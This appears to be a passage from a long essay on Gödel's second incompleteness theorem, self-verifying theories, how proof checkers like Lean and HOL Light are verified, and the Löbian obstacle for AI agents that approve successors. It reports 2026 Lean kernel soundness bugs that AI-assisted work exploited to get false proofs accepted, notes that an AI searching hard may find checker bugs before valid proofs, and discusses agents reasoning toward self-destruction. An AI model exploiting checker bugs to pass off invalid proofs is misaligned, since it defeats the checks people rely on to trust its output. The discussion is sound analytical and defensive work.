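The second incompleteness theorem does the most damage to a more sensible plan that David Hilbert had in the 1920s. He hoped to use elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which nobody seriously doubted, to prove that much stronger theories were consistent. Such a proof would have been useful. But if T does not prove its own consistency, no weaker theory contained in T can prove T's consistency either, so nobody can certify a strong theory using only a trusted part of it.

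### What a theory can prove about its own consistency

For each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. The natural way to show that axioms are consistent is to show that they are all true, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. This method fails in PA for all its axioms together, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But for each n, some formula defines truth for sentences in which "for every" and "there is" alternate at most n times.

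PA proves that any derivation of a contradiction from a finite set of axioms can be rewritten so that its formulas are not much more complex than the most complex axiom. A single partial definition of truth is then enough to rule out all such derivations. If a finite set of axioms had the same theorems as PA, PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible unless PA is inconsistent.

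Any contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) would use only finitely many axioms, and PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. This doesn't give a proof in PA that PA itself is consistent, because PA has a separate proof for each finite set, using more and more complex definitions of truth, and no single proof in PA covers them all.

PA comes even closer to proving its own consistency. It proves, in a single theorem, that for every number g the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable in PA. Weaver's argument has two cases. If g does not code such a proof, a finite computation verifies this, and PA can reproduce the computation. If g does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including this one. But PA does not prove the general statement "no number g codes a proof of 0 = 1", because that is the consistency of PA.

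A theory can therefore prove "every instance is provable" without proving "every instance holds". Weaver's argument works for any theory that includes PA, so no consistent theory of this kind allows the inference from the first statement to the second in general. Most attempts to get around the second incompleteness theorem depend on this inference.

A more practical approach is to limit the length of the proofs. For a fixed n, "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" is a finite claim. One could prove it by checking every string of that length, but the resulting proof would be exponentially long. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) credits Pavel Pudlák with showing that many natural theories T can prove this statement about themselves much more briefly, with proofs whose length is at most polynomial in n. Grobner notes that PA and ZF are among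 these theories. Any proof of the statement in T must still have at least about n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. Pudlák and, in unpublished work, Harvey Friedman established this lower bound by adapting Gödel's argument to proofs of limited length.

These proofs have the same weakness as an unlimited self-proof. If T had a contradiction n symbols long, T could derive from it, in a few more lines, that no contradiction of that length exists. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a reader, Ulphia, who finds only such limited statements meaningful and would want them proved in a theory weaker than PA. Pudlák and others conjecture that the lengths of those proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof short enough to show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

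In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) also conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" has no short contradictions. If these conjectures are right, Hilbert's plan fails even when limited to proofs short enough to write down.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

A theory can include an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA makes the resulting theory inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, because it proves its own consistency. Since 1993 Dan Willard has been finding weaker theories that remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

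The self-verifying theories that Willard (2020) describes in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* treat multiplication as a relation among three numbers rather than as a total function. They can express "x times y is z", but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Each squaring roughly doubles a number's digits, while adding a number to itself adds only one binary digit. The code numbers in Gödel's argument grow very quickly, and a theory that doesn't prove that such numbers exist cannot reproduce the argument.

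The exception is also fragile. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that two of his systems fail if one assumes that products always exist. These systems define consistency using semantic tableaux, a proof method that takes formulas apart and doesn't rely on intermediate lemmas. The 2020 paper shows that they also fail if the method is given "A or not A" as a logical axiom for every A, even though it could already prove each of these sentences.

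Willard's results are much more useful for showing where the second theorem stops applying than for helping an AI check itself. A theory of this sort can't prove that a program for multiplying two whole numbers always finishes, which is a very basic task in software verification. Its statement of its own consistency is also an axiom that Willard added, and the reason to believe it is Willard's proof, which is in ordinary mathematics and not in the theory.

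### Artemov's reading of consistency as a scheme

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that Gödel's theorem rules out less than people think. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) treats the consistency of PA as an infinite series of claims C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., where C(n) states that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To prove a series in PA, he requires a selector proof, which consists of a procedure that produces a PA proof of C(n) for any given n and a PA proof that the procedure always succeeds.

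His procedure takes a derivation and measures the complexity of its formulas. It then chooses a partial definition of truth that covers them and proves that every line of the derivation is true by that definition. Since 0 = 1 is false by that definition, it isn't one of the lines. PA proves that the procedure works for every derivation.

The reading is plausible because the principle of complete induction is also a series, with one instance for each formula, and textbooks prove it "in PA" by giving a recipe for proving any instance. Artemov also objects to the usual consistency sentence because it is false in some unintended models of PA. These models contain infinite "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of them, one of these "numbers" satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't code a real proof.

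In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that formal systems face "no intrinsic logical barrier preventing self-verification of their actual derivations", and explicitly extends this conclusion to AI.

Other logicians were unconvinced when Artemov first circulated the idea in 2019. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, replied that such techniques had long been known and that he saw no new philosophical insight in this one. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected that a fairly weak theory can use Weaver's two-case argument to prove "for every n, T proves C(n)" for every T that contains Robinson arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, called this a misunderstanding, because he had himself judged that notion inferior to his own proposal. Heck (2019) replied under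 the same title that Artemov's proof was just an informal version of the same thing.

In his 2026 paper, Artemov distinguishes his procedure from a rigged one that would first check whether n codes a contradiction and, if so, use the contradiction to "prove" that n doesn't. To exclude such tricks, he requires both a proof that a mathematician can follow as a meaningful argument and a formal version of it in PA, which shows that the argument needed no axioms from outside PA. He adds, fairly, that his opponents also rely on informal judgment when they dismiss Rosser's artificial consistency statement.

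But this requirement is then the only thing that makes a selector proof reassuring. Gadsby, who leaves the philosophical dispute open, shows that without it, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is PA, that condition holds trivially. Grobner extends Artemov's method to ZF and to every theory in the language of arithmetic that includes PA, without assuming that the theory is consistent. His result therefore covers PA plus 0 = 1, where the procedure will certify as free of contradiction even a derivation that ends in one.

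Readers are persuaded that PA is different because its axioms seem true. Anyone who accepts that they are true can argue in one line that PA is consistent, without any selector. Artemov does establish that the certificate for each single derivation requires nothing beyond PA. But getting from "PA proves C(n), for every n" to "C(n), for every n" still requires trusting PA's proofs, a step that no consistent theory of this kind can take in general. Grobner says that selector proofs do not challenge Gödel's theorem and do not yield □A → A. They therefore do not help an AI rely on its own theorems without rechecking them.

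### Proof in a stronger theory

Proofs that PA is consistent ordinarily use a theory that goes beyond PA, as Gentzen's did. The simplest such theory is PA plus its own reflection principle. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) points out that adding a theory's reflection principle always gives a strictly stronger theory if the original was consistent. The new theory does not prove its own reflection principle, so one can add that too and continue through the transfinite ordinals, combining all the theories so far after each infinite run of stages.

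Turing began the study of these progressions in 1939, using the reflection principle for single sentences. Feferman showed in 1962 that this version does not reach every truth of arithmetic, but that a stronger one, uniform reflection, does. Uniform reflection covers formulas with a variable: for every number x, if A(x) is provable, then A(x) holds. For every true sentence of arithmetic, some way of iterating uniform reflection, starting from PA, eventually proves it.

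This does not overcome incompleteness, because the proof relies on the freedom to describe the same theory in different ways. For example, suppose a program lists the axioms of PA while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program lists only the axioms of PA. Adding the axiom "the theory that this program lists is consistent" to PA then gives a theory that proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines, since a counterexample would make the listed theory inconsistent.

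Nobody learns anything about Goldbach's conjecture this way, because to know that the program lists only the axioms of PA, one must already know that the conjecture is true. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Turing's and Feferman's proofs both use non-standard descriptions of the axioms, and Feferman's uses them in increasingly entangled ways. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that Feferman himself emphasised how little the theorem helps anyone find out what is true.

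Without such tricks, each new theory in a progression proves the previous one consistent, but we then have to trust the new theory. In practice, people stop after a step or two, at a theory they were already willing to use. Developers of proof checkers do much the same.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its reflection principle?

A popular view is that accepting PA is enough to justify adding its reflection principle, even though PA doesn't prove it. On this view, someone who accepts PA is prepared to assert whatever PA proves, and the reflection principle only makes this explicit. More generally, accepting a theory implicitly commits a person to its reflection principle.

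*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a way to derive the commitment from two modest-looking principles. Roughly, the first is that a person's commitments stay the same when they replace a theory with another that verifiably has the same theorems. The second is that if every numerical instance of a formula is verifiably an axiom, the person is committed to the general statement.

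For any formula A(x) and each pair of numbers n and x, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A(x), then A(x)", and PA proves that it proves all of these statements. By the first principle, one may add them all as axioms without taking on anything new. By the second, one is then committed to uniform reflection, the general statement that for all n and x, if n codes a proof of A(x), then A(x). Neither principle has this consequence without the other.

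Together, the two principles let a person go from "every instance is provable" to "every instance holds". For a theory like PA, this is enough to yield its consistency. But a person has reason to take that step only if they already trust PA, so the derivation gives a doubter no new reason to believe PA is consistent.

Another objection is that the view would prevent anyone from accepting a weak theory without being committed to a stronger one. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a weak theory that many philosophers identify with the elementary reasoning Hilbert had in mind. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to it produces all of PA. Somebody who accepts only elementary reasoning would therefore be committed to PA, which they may have deliberately rejected. The philosopher Walter Dean argued in 2015 that such positions are coherent, and that accepting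 a theory therefore does not always commit someone to its reflection principle.

Adding a theory's reflection principle is safe if the theory is sound, because the principle is then true, but consistency alone is not enough. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but this theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so adding its reflection principle lets it prove 0 = 1. An AI that automatically added the reflection principle of whatever theory it was using would therefore make this consistent theory inconsistent.

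## How are proof checkers verified if no system can prove its own soundness?

A proof checker such as Lean, HOL Light or Rocq (called Coq until 2025) is a program that accepts or rejects proofs in one fixed formal system. Anyone who relies on a theorem that such a program has accepted is relying on three separate claims:

- The logic is consistent (and, for most purposes, sound).
- The program implements the logic correctly, so it accepts a sentence only if that sentence has a proof in the logic.
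- The theorem means what its users think it means.

Of the claims involved in verifying a proof checker, the second incompleteness theorem applies only to the claim that the checker's theory, T, is consistent. The program implements T correctly if, for every sentence A that it accepts, A is provable in T. T may well prove that the program does this, because the proof only has to compare a program with a definition. It doesn't need the step from "A is provable in T" to A, which Löb's theorem blocks. No formal system can settle whether a theorem means what its users intended, but that is because the answer depends partly on what they had in mind, not because of Gödel's theorems.

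### Small kernels and separate checkers

The usual defence against programming errors is to keep the code that has to be right very small. In a design that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof checker of the 1970s, only the kernel, a small piece of code, can create a theorem. Everything else, including any search procedure or AI that looks for proofs, has to go through the kernel. A bug outside the kernel may prevent the system from finding a proof, but shouldn't produce a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, which checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), has about 400 lines of code.

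Even a 400-line kernel can contain a mistake. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. For example, a function can take a true-or-false value x, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also called x and whose type is still open. Setting that type to true-or-false would make the two variables the same, so the function would return its input. The kernel has to rename a variable to prevent this, and early versions of HOL sometimes failed to.

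Another defence is to have the system write out the whole proof so that a separate program can check it again. Lean has several such programs, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### Verifying a checker with a checker

One can also prove that a kernel is correct. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, did this for most of the HOL Light kernel, using HOL Light itself. He described its terms and rules inside the logic, following the actual code closely, and gave each term a meaning in a universe of sets. He then proved that every rule preserves truth. For the full logic this would imply consistency, which HOL cannot prove about itself if it is consistent, so he proved two neighbouring results:

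1. Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
2. HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that all of HOL is consistent.

The two proofs are almost identical except in how large a set they need. Without the axiom of infinity, every basic type can be finite, and so can every type built from them, so any infinite set is large enough to hold them all. With the axiom, the types include one as large as the natural numbers, another as large as the set of all subsets of the natural numbers, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is larger than all of these, so the extra axiom supplies one. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, so the axiom is not exotic.

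Harrison points out that almost all the implementation bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. A soundness proof for HOL without that axiom is therefore enough to rule them out. Because of Gödel's theorem, this leaves unproved that the axiom of infinity itself causes no contradiction, but few HOL users worry about that.

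The proof had more ordinary gaps. It left out the rules for making definitions, and it used a simplified model of the programming language OCaml, whose text strings can change after a program creates them. A bug in HOL Light could also have let it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would show up in just that proof, and a different system, Isabelle/HOL, could recheck the proof.

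Later projects closed most of these gaps. Myreen, Owens and Kumar produced verified versions of each kernel function in CakeML, a programming language designed for verification. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended the soundness proof to definitions and connected it to a CakeML kernel. Kumar's 2016 dissertation also covers a verified compiler, so the kernel can run in a verified environment. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a working version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends to the machine code. That proof still assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists.

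Jared Davis's Milawa, from 2009, starts with a very simple proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones in stages. Before each replacement, the current checker verifies that whatever the new one accepts also has a proof in the original, simple form. Milawa's logic can't in general infer a statement from the fact that it has a proof, so Davis made the switch to a new checker a built-in rule. He and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL, a stronger logic than Milawa's, that the whole system is sound, including that rule and the machine code that runs the system.

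MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a verified checker for the core of Rocq, written in Rocq. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that MetaRocq's soundness proof depends on every computation the checker performs on well-formed terms eventually finishing. The project assumes this because a proof of it would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent. In 2024 it also assumed the correctness of the "guard checker", which decides whether recursive definitions are acceptable. This second assumption has little to do with Gödel and is arguably more worrying, because guard checkers have caused soundness bugs before.

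Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Proving the checker correct is harder. Carneiro had earlier proved Lean 3 consistent, assuming standard set theory plus any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. That proof does not directly cover some features added in Lean 4. He also found an error in his earlier proof that an expression has essentially only one type. The consistency proof still holds without that result, but a correctness proof for the checker needs some form of it, and in 2024 it was a conjecture.

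MetaCoq assumes termination, but that assumption would not work for Lean because some computations in Lean's type theory are known never to finish. Lean4Lean instead gives up after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions, a limit high enough to check Mathlib. Giving up makes it reject some valid proofs but never makes it accept an invalid one.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 extended the kernel to make it faster, which introduced some bugs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several more within weeks.

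Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (July 22, 2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement as proved. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

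Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

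The error concerned data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the definition had an unused parameter, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the mistake, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the trick worked even against comparator.

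skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Nanoda checked the parameter that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, fixed a week earlier, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A second checker helps much less if its author has translated the first one. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of these types.

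Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), published on August 10, list five fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth for a possible one. Two of the bugs could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The bug made Lean mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

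Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, so Lean's soundness bugs don't make it unusually bad.

De Moura calls the Collatz bug an error in Lean's implementation, not in its theory. Logics can also be faulty. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, was inconsistent, and an early HOL rule allowed bad definitions. But an inconsistent logic can also prove its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency, the kind Gödel's theorem rules out, would not have prevented the faulty logics or the faulty kernels.

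Harrison argued in his 2006 slides that bugs in theorem provers were unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That was reasonable when the people writing proofs were trying to find valid ones and would hit a bug only by accident. An AI that searches very hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Kernels now have to withstand deliberate attack, so it makes sense to run independently written checkers and keep them up to date.

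### Verifying software on a large scale

The same tools can prove things about other programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because each proof is about one particular program.

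The project started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. The proofs are about 180 million lines of Rocq. They also exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

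Anthropic compares this with seL4, a small operating system core whose verification took 20 person-years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that about nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries, many of them reusable. The comparison shows that proofs now take much less labor, but the two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 team proved that about 8,700 lines of C behave as a detailed specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program does not crash, so a compression library that returned the wrong file every time could pass. OpenNET reports one stronger result, in which Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard.

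EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only 239 specific ways into the libraries, within a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The test programs use a single thread. The proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't apply to the same library compiled for a laptop with an Intel chip, because that is a different program.

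Verification is starting to reach those chips too. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the family that includes Intel's processors. The proof covers the program's behaviour from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V and far more common.

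### When the specification is wrong

A proof can be correct and still not give its users what they wanted. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but a kernel cannot detect that omission.

Errors in real specifications are less obvious. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptography library by the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, so this is one side's account.

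kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running fuzz tests on a verified implementation of zlib. They turned up a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run, and a way to make the program stop responding. The article's own conclusion, which a reader quoted on Hacker News, was that both problems lay outside what the proofs covered. The proofs took the runtime for granted, and nobody had written a specification that ruled out the other failure.

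As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications are already the bottleneck. They describe an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize the code of a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

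### What an AI gains by writing checkable proofs

In September 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No one will read all of it, but the theorem's statement fits on one line, and anyone who can read Lean can check that this line, with the few definitions it uses, expresses what Fermat claimed.

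Someone who accepts this proof has to trust the kernel, Lean's axioms, the statement of the theorem, and the hardware and software that run the checker, but not Claude's reasoning. A correct kernel would reject an invalid proof even if Claude were dishonest or wrong about everything else. So an AI that cannot prove its own soundness can still give people strong reasons to believe particular things it has proved.

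This works best when the statement is much easier to understand than the proof. The specification for a large piece of software may be thousands of lines long, and if the AI writes that too, people have to check that it describes the right behavior. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries partly avoid this problem because they start from existing tests, but they prove only the properties those tests were meant to check.

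## Can an AI prove that a successor which reasons as it does is safe to build?

People can check an AI's finished proof without trusting the AI. An AI that wants to build another AI has a harder problem, because it has to approve the successor before the successor has proved anything. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (October 2013), describes a simple agent that cannot give this approval, even to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like tiles covering a floor.

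### The Löbian obstacle

The agent uses a theory T, which contains PA and some axioms about the agent's surroundings. It takes an action only after it has proved in T that the action is safe, where "safe" can stand for any exactly defined condition. One of its possible actions is to build a child. The child may have a faster computer and a better way of searching for proofs, but it uses the same theory and also acts only on proofs of safety. The parent has read the child's program and would like to reason as follows, for any action b:

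1. If the child takes b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the child takes b, then b is safe.

T proves line 1, which is a fact about the child's program. Line 2 is the reflection principle □A → A, where A is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. So the parent can use line 2 for every b only if it can first prove that every action open to the child is safe, in which case even a child that acted at random would be safe.

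This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. Even if T is sound, and everything the child does is therefore safe, the parent can't approve it. The obstacle also affects an agent that builds nothing, since an agent that keeps running is in effect its own successor. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a workshop on these problems, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

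The obstacle prevents T from certifying, in general, whatever a child might prove in T, but a theory that adds T's reflection principle can do this. T itself can also prove a good deal about the child, for example that it never acts without a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the obstacle when it describes it as "forbidding full certification of a structural successor".

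### Approving a successor without predicting it

The parent would not need line 2 if it knew exactly what the child would do. It could list the child's future actions and prove each one safe.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that in the cases that matter, the parent cannot work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had emphasized how hard it is for people to predict an agent smarter than they are. In their formal models, the parent is therefore allowed to make only general statements about its successor's actions, such as "every action that the child takes is safe".

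Reasoning about a smarter system under this restriction is called Vingean reflection. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. They did not need a proof, and being wrong would have done little harm. Soares and Fallenstein are concerned with cases that call for much higher confidence. They think current verification methods could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem.

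Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a further report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They studied agents that do because formal proof seemed to be the best available model of abstract reasoning, whereas the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

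### Why a chain of weaker theories runs out

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory. Suppose the parent uses T plus the uniform reflection principle for T, and the child uses only T. Line 2 is then one of the parent's axioms, and the argument is valid. But the child can use the same method only to approve a grandchild whose theory is weaker than T.

If the designers add reflection principles five times before they start, the family gets five generations of children, the last of which uses T. They could instead start at stage ω, the first infinite stage, whose theory combines all the finite stages, or further along the transfinite ordinals. But the first child of an agent at stage ω has to use a theory from some finite stage, and after that only finitely many generations remain. Any higher starting point also allows only finitely many generations, because every decreasing sequence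 of ordinals is finite.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, a parent that uses PA plus uniform reflection can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its child, which uses PA, can't. An AI would have to give up some of its ability to prove things each time it improved itself.

### Guarded axioms

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on this problem as a search for conditions under which agents can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical solutions that let the line of agents continue forever without falling below a fixed level of strength.

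One of them, called "Marcello's Waterfall" in the workshop summary, uses an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …. Each theory contains PA and the reflection principle for the next theory (if Uₙ₊₁ proves A, then A). So an agent that uses U₀ can approve a child that uses U₁, which can approve a grandchild that uses U₂.

In this simple form, the theories are inconsistent. They differ only in their numbering, so U₀ can prove that raising every number in a U₀ proof by one gives a U₁ proof. U₀ also has an axiom that whatever U₁ proves is true, so it can prove that whatever U₀ proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

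Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by putting a condition in front of each axiom, which acts as a guard:

> If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.

Assume that ZF is consistent. For any particular n, a finite computation shows that the condition holds, so Uₙ can remove the guard from its axiom and rely on Uₙ₊₁. To raise all the numbers in an arbitrary proof, however, U₀ would need to prove that the condition holds for every n. That is the statement that ZF is consistent, which U₀ does not prove.

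These guarded theories are consistent. If U₀ contained a contradiction, it would have to come from assuming in U₀ that a false theorem of U₁ is true. That false theorem would have to come from a false theorem of U₂, and so on forever. This reasoning can be carried out in a theory only a little stronger than PA, which would then prove that every guard holds and therefore that ZF is consistent. But such a theory is much too weak to prove that ZF is consistent, so U₀ contains no contradiction.

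The drawback is that U₀ proves something false. It proves that if the condition held for every n, raising the numbers would work after all and lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which would mean that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that uses U₀ could act on this false belief. The 748-state machine described earlier searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one, and the agent is certain that it will eventually halt. If the agent's task is to turn off a pump at some point, it can prove that a plan to turn off the pump when the machine halts will succeed, but the pump would actually run forever.

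### The parameter κ

The other solution, parametric polymorphism, does not require any false beliefs about arithmetic. The theory, Tκ, is T with a new symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that the theory does not specify. It also has these axioms, one for each sentence A:

> If κ > 0 and Tκ proves A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

This is consistent if T is sound, which can be shown by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition fails, so everything that Tκ proves is true for κ = 0. That is what the axioms state when κ is 1, so they are true for κ = 1, and so is everything that Tκ proves. The same step extends this to every larger value of κ.

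Each agent in the line now uses the same theory, Tκ, and takes an action only after proving that it keeps things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose that building the child takes one step and is safe in itself. The child will act only if it has proved that its action keeps things safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can conclude from this that the action keeps things safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step spent building the child gives the κ safe steps that the parent had to prove. If κ is 0, the parent had nothing to prove.

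The parent's theorem is true for every value of κ, so people who trust T can conclude that things will stay safe for any number of steps. The agent can't conclude this, because it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If its theory included κ > 0 as an axiom, the theory would have the full reflection principle for every sentence that doesn't mention κ, and so would be inconsistent.

It is also unclear what κ should mean to the agent. The workshop summary reports Yudkowsky's complaint that such an agent trusts its future versions only because they are in the future, and does not trust an exact copy of itself about what to do now. Suppose the agent faces a difficult decision and sees a copy in the same situation work out the problem and choose an action. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, but it still has to repeat the work.

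A commenter on the summary thought that the agent should have to repeat the work. Otherwise, somebody could tell the agent that it was about to take a certain action, and it would conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The summary therefore now includes the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own. That seems logically right to me, but it means the agent has to know where its copy's decision came from.

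### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose a line of agents must make sure that a button gets pressed, with no deadline. Each agent can either press the button or leave it to the next agent. An agent that uses the guarded theory U₀ can reason like this: "My successor will act only on a proof in U₁ that the button gets pressed. Whatever U₁ proves is true. So if I leave the button alone, it will get pressed." Its successor reasons the same way about U₂. Every agent proves that the button will get pressed and leaves it to the next, so nobody ever presses it.

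A comment on *Tiling Agents*, posted on the Alignment Forum, notes that an agent's proof that an action achieves a goal does not in general guarantee that the goal is achieved. The guarantee fails here because the guarded theories are unsound. If they were sound, "the button gets pressed" would be true.

Agents that use Tκ avoid the paradox. To leave the button to its successor, such an agent would have to prove that the button gets pressed even if κ is 0, but in that case no axiom lets it rely on the successor's proof. So it has to press the button itself. According to the workshop summary, a modified version of the guarded theories, the "consistency waterfall", also avoids the paradox.

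A deadline also removes the problem. If somebody has to press the button by noon, the last agent before noon cannot leave it to anyone else. The paradox therefore matters mainly for goals that an agent can put off forever without reaching a point where it has definitely failed.

### Weaver's four paradoxes

Much of the difficulty appears even if nobody builds a successor that can act. Weaver, a mathematician who had attended a MIRI workshop on the subject, described four situations in which his machine, which may act only once it has proved a sentence A, seems to know enough to act but isn't allowed to:

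| Kind of trust | What the machine knows | Can it act if □A also counts as permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant that uses the same theory has proved A | Yes |
| Reflective | It could prove A itself, but the proof would be too long to write out | Yes |
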